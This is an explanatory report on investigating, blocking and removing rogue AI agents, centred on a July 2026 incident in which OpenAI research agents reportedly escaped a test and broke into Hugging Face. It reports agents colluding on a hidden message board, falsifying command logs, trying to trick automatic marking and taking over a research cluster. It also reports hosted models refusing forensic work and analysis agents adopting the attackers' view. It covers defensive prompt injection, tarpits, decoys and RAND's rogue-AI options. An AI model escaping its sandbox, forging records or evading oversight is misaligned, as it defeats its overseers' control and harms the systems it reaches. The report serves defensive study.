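AI agents can leave behind more evidence than a team of people can read, so defenders use AI to read it when they investigate a flag. The best-documented example followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How Hugging Face investigated

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion using a language model that tries to separate real threats from routine activity in its security records. The intrusion became apparent when several signals were considered together. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry group's post-mortem, explains in a post for the training company SANS that each of the intruder's early probes looked too minor to pass on to a person.

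An invented example shows why combining signals helps. Suppose one server in 10,000 is under attack, and several kinds of odd event are each five times as likely on a server under attack as on any other. Seeing one kind of event on a server raises the chance that it is under attack to only 0.05%. Seeing six kinds raises it to 61%, provided they are independent, because each multiplies the odds by five.

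The alarm came too late to keep the attackers out. They spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's internal systems before the company cut them off on Monday, July 13. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some of the delay came from waiting for a person to act.

While stopping the attack, the team recovered some of the attacker's logs from an outside server that the attacking agents had used as a base. It then used its own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. These agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the traces the intruder had left, worked out which passwords and access keys it had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. In its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More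 on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company counts about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, which the team checked against its own platform's logs.

The team had first tried commercial models hosted by their developers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Forensic analysis means submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, so the analysis sent no stolen passwords outside the company. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the code the attacker had encrypted.

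GLM-5.2 was useful partly because its safeguards are loose. On July 8, the day before the attack began, CAISI reported that these safeguards allow the model to help agents develop working attacks. CAISI also judged the model to be as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February.

### Finding out who the attacker was

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The attackers were in fact OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI was running with some safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that an unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol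 for about 5%.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how the two companies made the connection.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face access keys among its agents' files and contacts the company, which had already replaced two of them |
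| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. So the identification came from two companies comparing records, and did not need a watermark, a classifier or a model fingerprint.

OpenAI could have found out sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced another alert to a run of the same cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A third alert, on July 5, led OpenAI to close some security holes, and it resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" these and other signs. More alerts might not have helped, since the staff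 who received these did not understand what they meant.

### What the reversal does to the police-and-suspects picture

A closed model running in its developer's own laboratory broke into Hugging Face. The approved commercial models refused to help investigate, and the investigation relied on a downloaded model. Proposals to have sanctioned systems police unsanctioned ones tend to assume instead that the danger comes from unsupervised models.

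One case cannot show which kind of model is more dangerous overall, and GLM-5.2's loose restrictions would help a criminal just as much. Z.ai emphasizes defensive uses. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it now offers to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open models will soon be as capable as the models that attacked Hugging Face.

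Supervision did matter once OpenAI recognised what had happened. The company stopped the tests on July 20 and had stopped all training and use of the research model by July 25. It also had detailed records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. If the attacker had been a downloaded model on a private machine, investigators might have had no one to contact and no transcripts to read.

I would therefore stop using the distinction between sanctioned and unsanctioned systems to decide which ones to suspect, since defenders need to watch approved agents as well. I would still keep it, because it helps an investigator identify who can supply records and switch a system off.

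### Why attribution changes the response

RAND ran the exercise with a simulated National Security Council four times. Participants wanted very different, incompatible responses to the cyberattack depending on whether they attributed it to China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Many thought that if a rogue agent was responsible, it might have spread too far for any response to work. Their priorities for preparation were rapid AI and cyber analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

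The Hugging Face case had the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. The damage to Hugging Face's systems would have been the same if the intruder had been a Chinese company's model, but Schneier points out that the result would have been an international crisis. Instead, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated together.

Identifying the attacker took a week after Hugging Face had shut it out. During that delay, from July 13 to July 19, OpenAI's agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Matching the two companies' records earlier might have stopped them. If a government had blamed a foreign power that week, it would have been wrong, and its response would have left the agents running.

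### How far to trust AI investigators

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research later carried out an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, an opinion piece for Semafor (Albergotti, 2026), compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels, which would take one person 27 years to read at a novel a day.

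The investigators used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. The resulting detailed history showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues say an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

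They also found their AI investigators unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified records overlooked those of the agent that had started the main message board. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often buried the most important findings.

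The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the attacking agents were plotting together.

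A second opinion from the same model is weak confirmation because it may repeat the first one's mistakes, just as several detectors built on GPT-2 wrongly flagged the same essays. A further worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. In *digital pantograph*, Sloan imagines a model that reads its relatives' transcripts and falsely reports that it found nothing. Sloan adds that even an honest model answers only the questions it is given, while people who read the documents themselves think of new ones.

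Some of the trouble came from the evidence rather than the reader. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that their understanding of the agents' aims then "shifted greatly". The investigators learned only on that visit that some agents had falsified their records.

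The investigators mostly used ordinary remedies. They rewrote their prompts, checked the most important claims by hand, and had the analysis agents support their arguments with evidence in a form a person could follow. To estimate how much of the agents' activity on the board they had captured, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. The estimate was a little over 90%. This check is stronger than a second AI opinion because it compares two separate records.

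Albergotti concludes that countering rogue AI with friendly AI "came up short" in a real test. Greenblatt, who called the work a "slop-vestigation", is nearly as pessimistic. He thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than the help better AI provides. These agents reasoned in readable English, but future ones may not. Future incidents may also involve far more activity, and investigators may have stronger reasons to fear sabotage by their own tools.

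But METR and Redwood were trying to explain the motives of hundreds of agents after the event. Hugging Face used AI for the narrower task of noticing an intruder and working out what it had touched, which seems to have worked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the access keys that OpenAI later found among its agents' files. This only partly supports the conclusion, because Hugging Face was also replacing keys as a precaution. The company's disclosure gives no error rate for its analysis agents, and Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

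The AI-assisted investigations reached different conclusions about the agents' motives. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could trick it. I would trust an AI investigator a good deal on which files an intruder opened, where other records can confirm the answer, but much less on why it opened them.

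### Preparing for an investigation

The simplest preparation is to have a capable model ready on one's own hardware. Hugging Face recommends this, and *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends it for organisations that run autonomous agents. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after the disclosure, explains how to do it. The model should be vetted beforehand, for example by having it analyse an old incident whose explanation is already known. The vetting should also cover the specific work the model will do. *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (eWeek, 2026) describes independent tests in which GLM-5.2 did well on some security investigations, but cautions that they don't show it matches the best closed models at every kind of security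 work.

Defenders can also arrange access to hosted models. METR and Redwood ran into OpenAI's cybersecurity filters too, until OpenAI gave them an exemption, which they describe as crucial. Gadi Evron of the Cloud Security Alliance, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model*, wants defenders to have priority access to both commercial and open-weight models that are good at this work. IMDA, however, advises that commercial models block large volumes of real attack commands, which is what Hugging Face was submitting. A provider can follow both recommendations by blocking such commands from unknown customers and exempting investigators whose identity it has checked.

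Such an exemption has to exist before the attack. As Lee puts it, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Using a hosted model for the analysis also sends stolen passwords to another company and lets the provider decide who counts as a defender. This is especially awkward when the provider is a suspect. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they relied on OpenAI's model and data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

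Any investigating model needs records that the suspect could not change. IMDA recommends logging an agent's every command and web request in durable storage. In at least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts (about 7%), agents had made the record show one command while the machine ran another. All the cases that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. Logs are safer on a separate system that the agent cannot write to, and investigators can compare them with a second, independent record, such as network traffic. An attacker who expects an AI to read the logs might also plant instructions in them, as Palisade's decoys do for visiting agents.

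People should then check a random sample of the AI's conclusions, including cases it dismissed as harmless. Suppose an AI reads 1,300 transcripts and a person rereads 60 of them. If the person finds no mistakes, the AI's error rate is probably below about 5%, but that could still mean about 60 wrong verdicts. If the AI had wrongly cleared just five transcripts, the sample would have only a 21% chance of including any of them. Random checks are therefore good at catching a careless investigator but poor at catching one that hides a few important facts. To catch the latter, people have to read the most important transcripts themselves, whatever the AI concluded about them.

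## Blocking, disabling and removing unsanctioned systems

A company can turn almost any visitor away from its own website, but it cannot lawfully break into the visitor's computer, even if it is sure the visitor is a hostile AI agent. Measures that need someone else's cooperation, such as a hosting company's, fall between these extremes. In general, the further a countermeasure reaches beyond the defender's own systems, the more bystanders it can harm and the more legal authority it needs.

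### Refusing, slowing and isolating visitors

Fixing weaknesses in one's own systems doesn't affect anyone else's and may achieve more than any trap. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small open-weight model try to steal records from a mock service that leaked a secret key on one of its pages. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 after Ghifiardi removed the page, and in all 20 when the page instead offered a fake key that cut off anyone who used it. The fake key prevented no more thefts than removing the page, but it identified and blocked the attacker in 19 sessions. The experiment tested only one weak attacker on one target, and zero thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

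Blocking can stop an attacker quickly without disrupting legitimate users. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, the system refused an attacker's valid key about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But traps can also catch legitimate agents. One had the correct key in its instructions but used one that looked leaked instead, and the system cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends short, reversible blocks for this reason. Blocking an internet address can also shut out other people who share it.

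A website can slow a suspicious visitor instead of refusing it. A three-second delay hardly bothers a person who opens ten pages, but it adds more than eight hours to the work of an agent that makes 10,000 requests one after another. An agent that sends many requests at once loses much less time.

Isolation lets the attack continue somewhere harmless. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read each web application's code in advance and plan fake pages and passwords for it. Once a visitor used one of these, or attacked a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, software sent all the visitor's later requests to a separate copy of the application that contained no real secrets.

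The defence reduced successful break-ins by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. Roh and colleagues had designed it around that model and those tasks, so a better test is ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ARTEX succeeded in 35 of 60 tasks without the defence and in none with it. Some of the defended runs were invalid, which left 30 tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without the defence and the defended run was valid. ARTEX's true success rate against the defence on those tasks could still be as high as 11.6%.

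In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy while the real application stayed intact. Diverting an attacker to a copy can therefore protect a system whose flaws nobody has found yet, provided the defense identifies the attacker before the damaging request arrives. Identification was easier in the laboratory, where every request from the attacker came through one known channel. On the internet, an attacker who changes address would look like a new visitor. A customer diverted by mistake might also place an order in the copy, where no one would see it.

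These measures do not normally require special legal authority, because the defender controls the systems involved. Consumer and discrimination law may still limit whom a business can turn away.

### Text that tells an agent to stop

Palisade's decoys expose AI agents through prompt injection, which means planting instructions for a language model to read. A website owner can use the same technique to make an intruding agent stop.

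*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tested four kinds of text meant to stop AI agents from carrying out harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws. The paper's own method, AutoGuard, automatically searches for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The other three were a direct order to stop, a warning that cited real laws, and a string of characters optimised to trigger refusal. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, two open-weight models (Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6) and an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed.

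The second and third columns below show the share of agents that stopped as soon as they read the text, excluding agents that had already refused the task. The last column shows how the same text affected agents doing legitimate work.

| Text on the page | Harmful agents stopped, average | Uncensored Qwen stopped | Legitimate tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
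| Direct order | 46.3% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 0% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard's best result was 98%, for agents on Grok-4.3 that could see images. But its average fell to 16% when the agents' own instructions were to ignore such signals. These figures are upper limits, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent still working received the text, while a real agent might never open the page.

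The harm to legitimate agents is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 agents running on GPT-5.2 visit a site, and ten of them have harmful tasks. AutoGuard would stop about five of the ten, while the number of legitimate tasks completed would fall from about 779 to 218. The site would lose more than 100 legitimate tasks for each harmful agent it stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only where an agent could do serious harm, such as on payment or bulk data export pages. This would limit the harm to legitimate agents, but they acknowledge that none of the four texts can reliably distinguish harmful tasks from legitimate ones.

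### Misleading an agent and wasting its effort

A defender can also give an agent false information. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for hiding real assets, exposing AI intruders and trapping them in useless work. For example, a defender can plant so many false leads that the agent loses track of the real one. Most of the techniques don't rely on prompt injection.

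Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested most of the techniques individually on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1-70B. When an agent read the planted material, the techniques worked 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. They then planted ten items on each of 11 practice machines and had an agent based on GPT-4o attack each machine three times. The agent failed in all 33 attempts. In the abstract, they call this a 100% success rate, but the agent had never completed the break-in step on four of the machines even without the defences.

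An attacker who knows about the traps can try to ignore anything suspicious but, like a detector, will miss some traps and reject some genuine information. An agent warned about the techniques in its instructions fell for only 1% of the traps, but it also rejected 94% of the genuine information. Combining several methods worked better, with the agent falling for 14% of the traps and rejecting 25% of the genuine information. At the 14% rate, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate a 78% chance that at least one of ten traps would work. Their calculation assumes the traps are independent, so it overstates the defender's chances if an agent that recognises one trap tends to recognise the others.

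*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that waits until an AI agent has broken into a decoy and then uses prompt injection to lead it into a *tarpit*, an endless set of fake folders. Each listing can be thousands of lines long, which makes the attacker pay for more computing. In the experiments, agents never tried to turn back once they were inside. Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs across the tarpit and a second mode that counterattacks, and the attackers succeeded in fewer than 3%.

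Those results are for OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) wrote that developers increasingly train models and build agent software to resist injected instructions. The weakness that lets a website stop a criminal's agent also lets criminals hijack customers' agents, so developers have good reason to fix it. Defences based on prompt injection will probably become less effective against new models. They may keep working for longer against old downloaded copies, which developers can't update remotely.

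Website owners generally need no special authority to mislead an agent on their own site, but the planted material must not confuse people or break software they rely on. Mantis hides its instructions from human readers, which avoids confusing them but does not protect a benign agent that finds the decoy. The legal position is less clear if the planted text causes damage on the visitor's computer.

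### How altered open-weight models respond

These defences depend on different model behaviours, and changing a model's weights can remove one without affecting another. Legal warnings rely on a model's tendency to refuse to help with crime, so they should fail once someone has removed that tendency. They did fail with the uncensored Qwen, which stopped for the legal warning in only 0.2% of runs.

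The same model stopped in more than a third of runs with AutoGuard, and also in more than a third with the direct order. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing safety training mainly changes how a model responds to its user, and that the model still tends to follow other text that looks like an instruction. False leads should also work on a model that refuses nothing, because they give it wrong information about its target.

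The evidence on altered models is thin, however. Lee and colleagues tested one safety-stripped model and ran each combination of model and text once. Mantis's published tests did not include an open-weight model. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used a standard version of Llama, and Roh and colleagues did not report altering their DeepSeek model. The person who altered Qwen seems to have wanted it to answer anything rather than resist these defences. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues did train GPT-4o to recognise their traps, which reduced the defences' success rate from 84% to 11%, but the model then rejected about half of the genuine information. Someone with open weights could do similar training without a provider's permission.

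Even unaltered models vary widely in how often they stop. Averaged over all four texts, agents running on GPT-5.2 stopped 46% of the time, but those running on Gemma 4 stopped only 9% of the time. A defender who knew which model was attacking could choose a more suitable response. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoys that required visitors to write something or name their model before they could get what they wanted. These decoys identified the attacking model among 15 candidates with about 90% accuracy, but a privately altered model would not be among the candidates.

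### Withdrawing hosting, accounts and downloads

A defender that can't stop an agent on its own site can ask the companies the agent depends on to withdraw their services. A cloud company can switch off a server, a model provider can close an account, and a website that distributes models can delete one. Their terms of service usually let them do this without a court order. Outsiders can report abuse or, if they have legal grounds, ask a court to compel the company to act, but a foreign company may ignore both the report and the court order.

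Shutting down a rented server stops whatever is running on it, but not copies elsewhere. Closing an account achieves even less if the operator can switch to another provider, as the hackers that Hunt.io investigated could, or run a downloaded model instead.

Takedowns can also affect far more people than their targets. In June 2014, a US court let Microsoft take control of internet domains belonging to the company No-IP, which criminals had used to direct malware. Microsoft intended to let legitimate traffic through, but a technical error interrupted service for what No-IP said were millions of innocent users. Suspending a cloud customer because of one suspicious agent could likewise interrupt every other service on that customer's account.

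Removing a model from a public website only prevents new downloads from that site. Copies already downloaded keep working, and their owners can share them. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon leaked the weights. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files continued to circulate through peer-to-peer networks, which have no central server to shut down.

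Removal is still useful in the first hours after a release, when few copies exist, and it can make a dangerous model harder for casual users to find. But it inconveniences legitimate users, including researchers who study the model's dangers. Lee and colleagues, for example, got their uncensored Qwen from Hugging Face, where it was the most popular version of its kind.

### Entering other people's machines

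If no company will switch off a copy, a defender might try to disable it by breaking into the machine that runs it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act broadly prohibits accessing someone else's computer without authorisation. It exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not victims who retaliate. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given victims a limited legal defence, but neither became law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar prohibition.

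Mantis's counterattack shows how easily an automated defence can cross this line. It plants text that leads the attacking agent to run a program, which gives the defender control of the agent's machine. This achieves little if the attacker runs the agent in a sealed environment. Pasquini and colleagues tested the method only on isolated systems and acknowledge that it raises legal and ethical concerns. *Say Shibboleth*, which shares two authors with the Mantis paper, says such methods are not generally applicable because they "can be considered a form of hack-back". It would be risky for a defender to rely in court on the argument that the agent chose to run the program.

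The ban on striking back also protects bystanders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face operated partly from an outside server, and many criminals work through hijacked computers. A victim who disables the machine attacking them may disable a hospital's server. If that machine runs its own automatic defence, each system may treat the other as the attacker.

The closest precedent for lawful removal is the operation against PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government used to control infected Windows computers. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. French police and the French security company Sekoia led the international operation.

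The removal worked as follows:

1. Sekoia took over the internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions.
2. It found that this version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself.
3. The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not interfere with a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents.
4. A court authorised the FBI to send the command to infected computers in the United States.
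5. The FBI asked internet providers to notify the owners, most of whom had not known about the infection.

An AI agent that has spread to hijacked computers would be a similar case, because the owners would presumably want it gone. Since December 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts, so investigators do not have to apply in each one. But a language model has no built-in command to delete itself, and an agent may not depend on any single address. Investigators would have to find another way in and write their own removal program, and that program would be much more likely than a built-in command to damage the owners' files. They would also have to find every copy, since one that survived might spread again.

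The precedent offers little support for removing a model that the computer's owner installed on purpose. Running an open-weight model is not in itself a crime in the United States, and a warrant requires evidence connected to a crime. If police have such evidence, they can seize the hardware. Seizure is slower than deleting the model remotely, but it preserves the evidence and is less likely to affect the wrong machine. American warrants also do not give the FBI authority over computers in other countries, which is one reason the PlugX operation needed foreign partners.

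### Releasing AI against a rogue AI

In the most extreme scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. Two of the options involve releasing another AI.

*Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. They would have to break into new systems, stay there, and keep modifying themselves to suit different computers and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally, they would have an off switch for use after the crisis.

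These abilities would also make the vermin dangerous. The vermin would take computing power from hospitals and power companies as well as from the rogue AI. Vermeer treats the off switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover and use it. Some copies might also lose the switch by accident as they modify themselves. Those copies would survive when someone used it and could go on spreading.

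*Hunter/killer AI* would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It too would have to break into computers. It would also need to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it could do both. It may be too slow to win if it has to wait for human approval, but giving it enough independence to win may make it as hard to control as the rogue AI. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep it under control.

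Software much simpler than AI has already caused damage while removing a harmful program. In August 2003, a program called Welchia spread through the same Windows flaw as a harmful one called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its search for more computers generated so much traffic that it disrupted many networks. Welchia caused this disruption even though it could not learn or modify itself and was apparently doing what its author intended.

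The other two options would do more direct damage to society. An internet shutdown could slow the rogue AI's spread and keep its copies from coordinating, but it would not delete them, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet. One way to shut down the internet would be to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's central servers are based in the United States, but stored copies of the directory would keep much of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder, since it has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 existing or planned undersea cables.

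An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space might destroy the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings might protect many of the computers, and damage to power grids could cripple the human response. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

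Vermeer considers the AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Releasing them would mean breaking into computers all over the world, far beyond what any American warrant could authorise. Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures, but notes that if the authorities know where the AI is running, cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be a better choice than an electromagnetic pulse. Governments could agree in advance on who may order such a cut and how to coordinate it across borders.

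## Who chooses the sanctioned systems and who gains

Every method, from watermarking to removal, depends on first deciding which systems are approved. Whoever decides can shut a competitor out of a market, deliberately or by accident. Critics call this *regulatory capture*, meaning that companies shape their own regulations to their advantage.

The charge combines four claims, and some could be true while others are false:

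- Compliance costs fall hardest on small developers.
- The companies that hold detection keys and data decide what counts as approved.
- Blocking models by country of origin removes cheap competitors.
- Restricting access to strong models leaves outsiders less able to defend themselves.

### Who is making the argument

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. He acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier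 as a whole.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He had already told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Sacks also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

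Amodei and Sacks both have something to gain. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it has since done. Sacks is a venture capitalist and advises a president who opposes formal regulation of the industry.

In August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay supporting "delivering superintelligence to everyone". The Center for AI Safety reads it as criticising the idea that the strongest open-weight models are too dangerous to release. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so free models hurt it less than they hurt rivals that sell access. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models themselves.

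### Compliance costs and impossible duties

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. If audits, legal advice and a detection service cost $2 million a year, a developer with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, and one with $5 million would spend 40%.

The best measurements are of the effects of an earlier law, the EU's 2018 privacy regulation (GDPR). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites dropped smaller technology suppliers more often than larger ones, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17% in the short run.

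The usual reply is that AI rules can exempt small companies, whereas the privacy regulation mostly did not. Amodei's proposals are for frontier laboratories, and few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act also caps fines for small companies at the lower of two limits, a fixed sum or a share of turnover. For a breach where those limits are €15 million and 3%, a small company with €10 million in turnover would risk at most €300,000.

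However, open-weight models tend to reach a given level of ability within months of the best closed ones. If a rule exempts only models below a fixed level, smaller developers will gradually lose the exemption unless someone keeps raising the level.

For publishers of open weights, the larger problem may be duties they cannot meet however much they spend. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has proposed a rule that would pass contractors' obligations on to the developers of the AI they use. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Nvidia objected because the rule would exclude open models, whose publishers may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, objected to taking on the responsibility.

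A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act raises the same difficulty. It would require covered developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. If it covered open-weight models, developers could not do this to copies that other people had already downloaded.

These examples support the claim that compliance rules can disadvantage open models, but they do not show that closed developers want this. Google and OpenAI joined Nvidia, Meta and more than 200 other companies in a July letter urging the government to protect open-weight models. Signing a letter commits a company to little, and both companies publish some open models of their own. Still, their signatures suggest that not every seller of closed models is trying to get rid of open ones.

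### Keys, data and secret criteria

A watermark key gives a provider limited power over competitors because it works only on the provider's own output. The provider could still abuse the key by refusing tests to people it disliked or by wrongly denying that a text was its own. Outsiders cannot easily check such a denial because they do not have the key.

A company that keeps an allowlist can use it to block a competitor's agent altogether. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, already keeps a list of verified bots that its customers can let through. Websites can make exceptions, but many small ones will probably keep the default.

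Government approval can have a similar effect even when it is voluntary. In August the White House completed a framework under which developers can submit frontier models for up to 30 days of security review before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to ask that the framework be published. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

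Hiding the test questions may be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them. That does not justify hiding who must take the test, how long it lasts, or what happens after a failure, because a small developer cannot prepare for criteria it has never seen.

The framework at first exempted open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A week later, officials told WIRED that they expected to include open models once these reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the same plan.

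Officials had reason to worry whether they included open models in the approval process or left them out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed WIRED's account of the discussions in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). If only closed models could earn official approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper. But a review of up to 30 days could slow open developers down. A month matters in this market, where the leading open-weight model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 64 days after the closed model it matched.

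An exemption can therefore hurt the developers it is meant to protect. It is probably better to let open developers request a review, without requiring one below the frontier, and to publish the criteria. Buyers could still make the review effectively mandatory, since a small developer has little choice if insurers and government departments demand it.

### Blocking by country of origin

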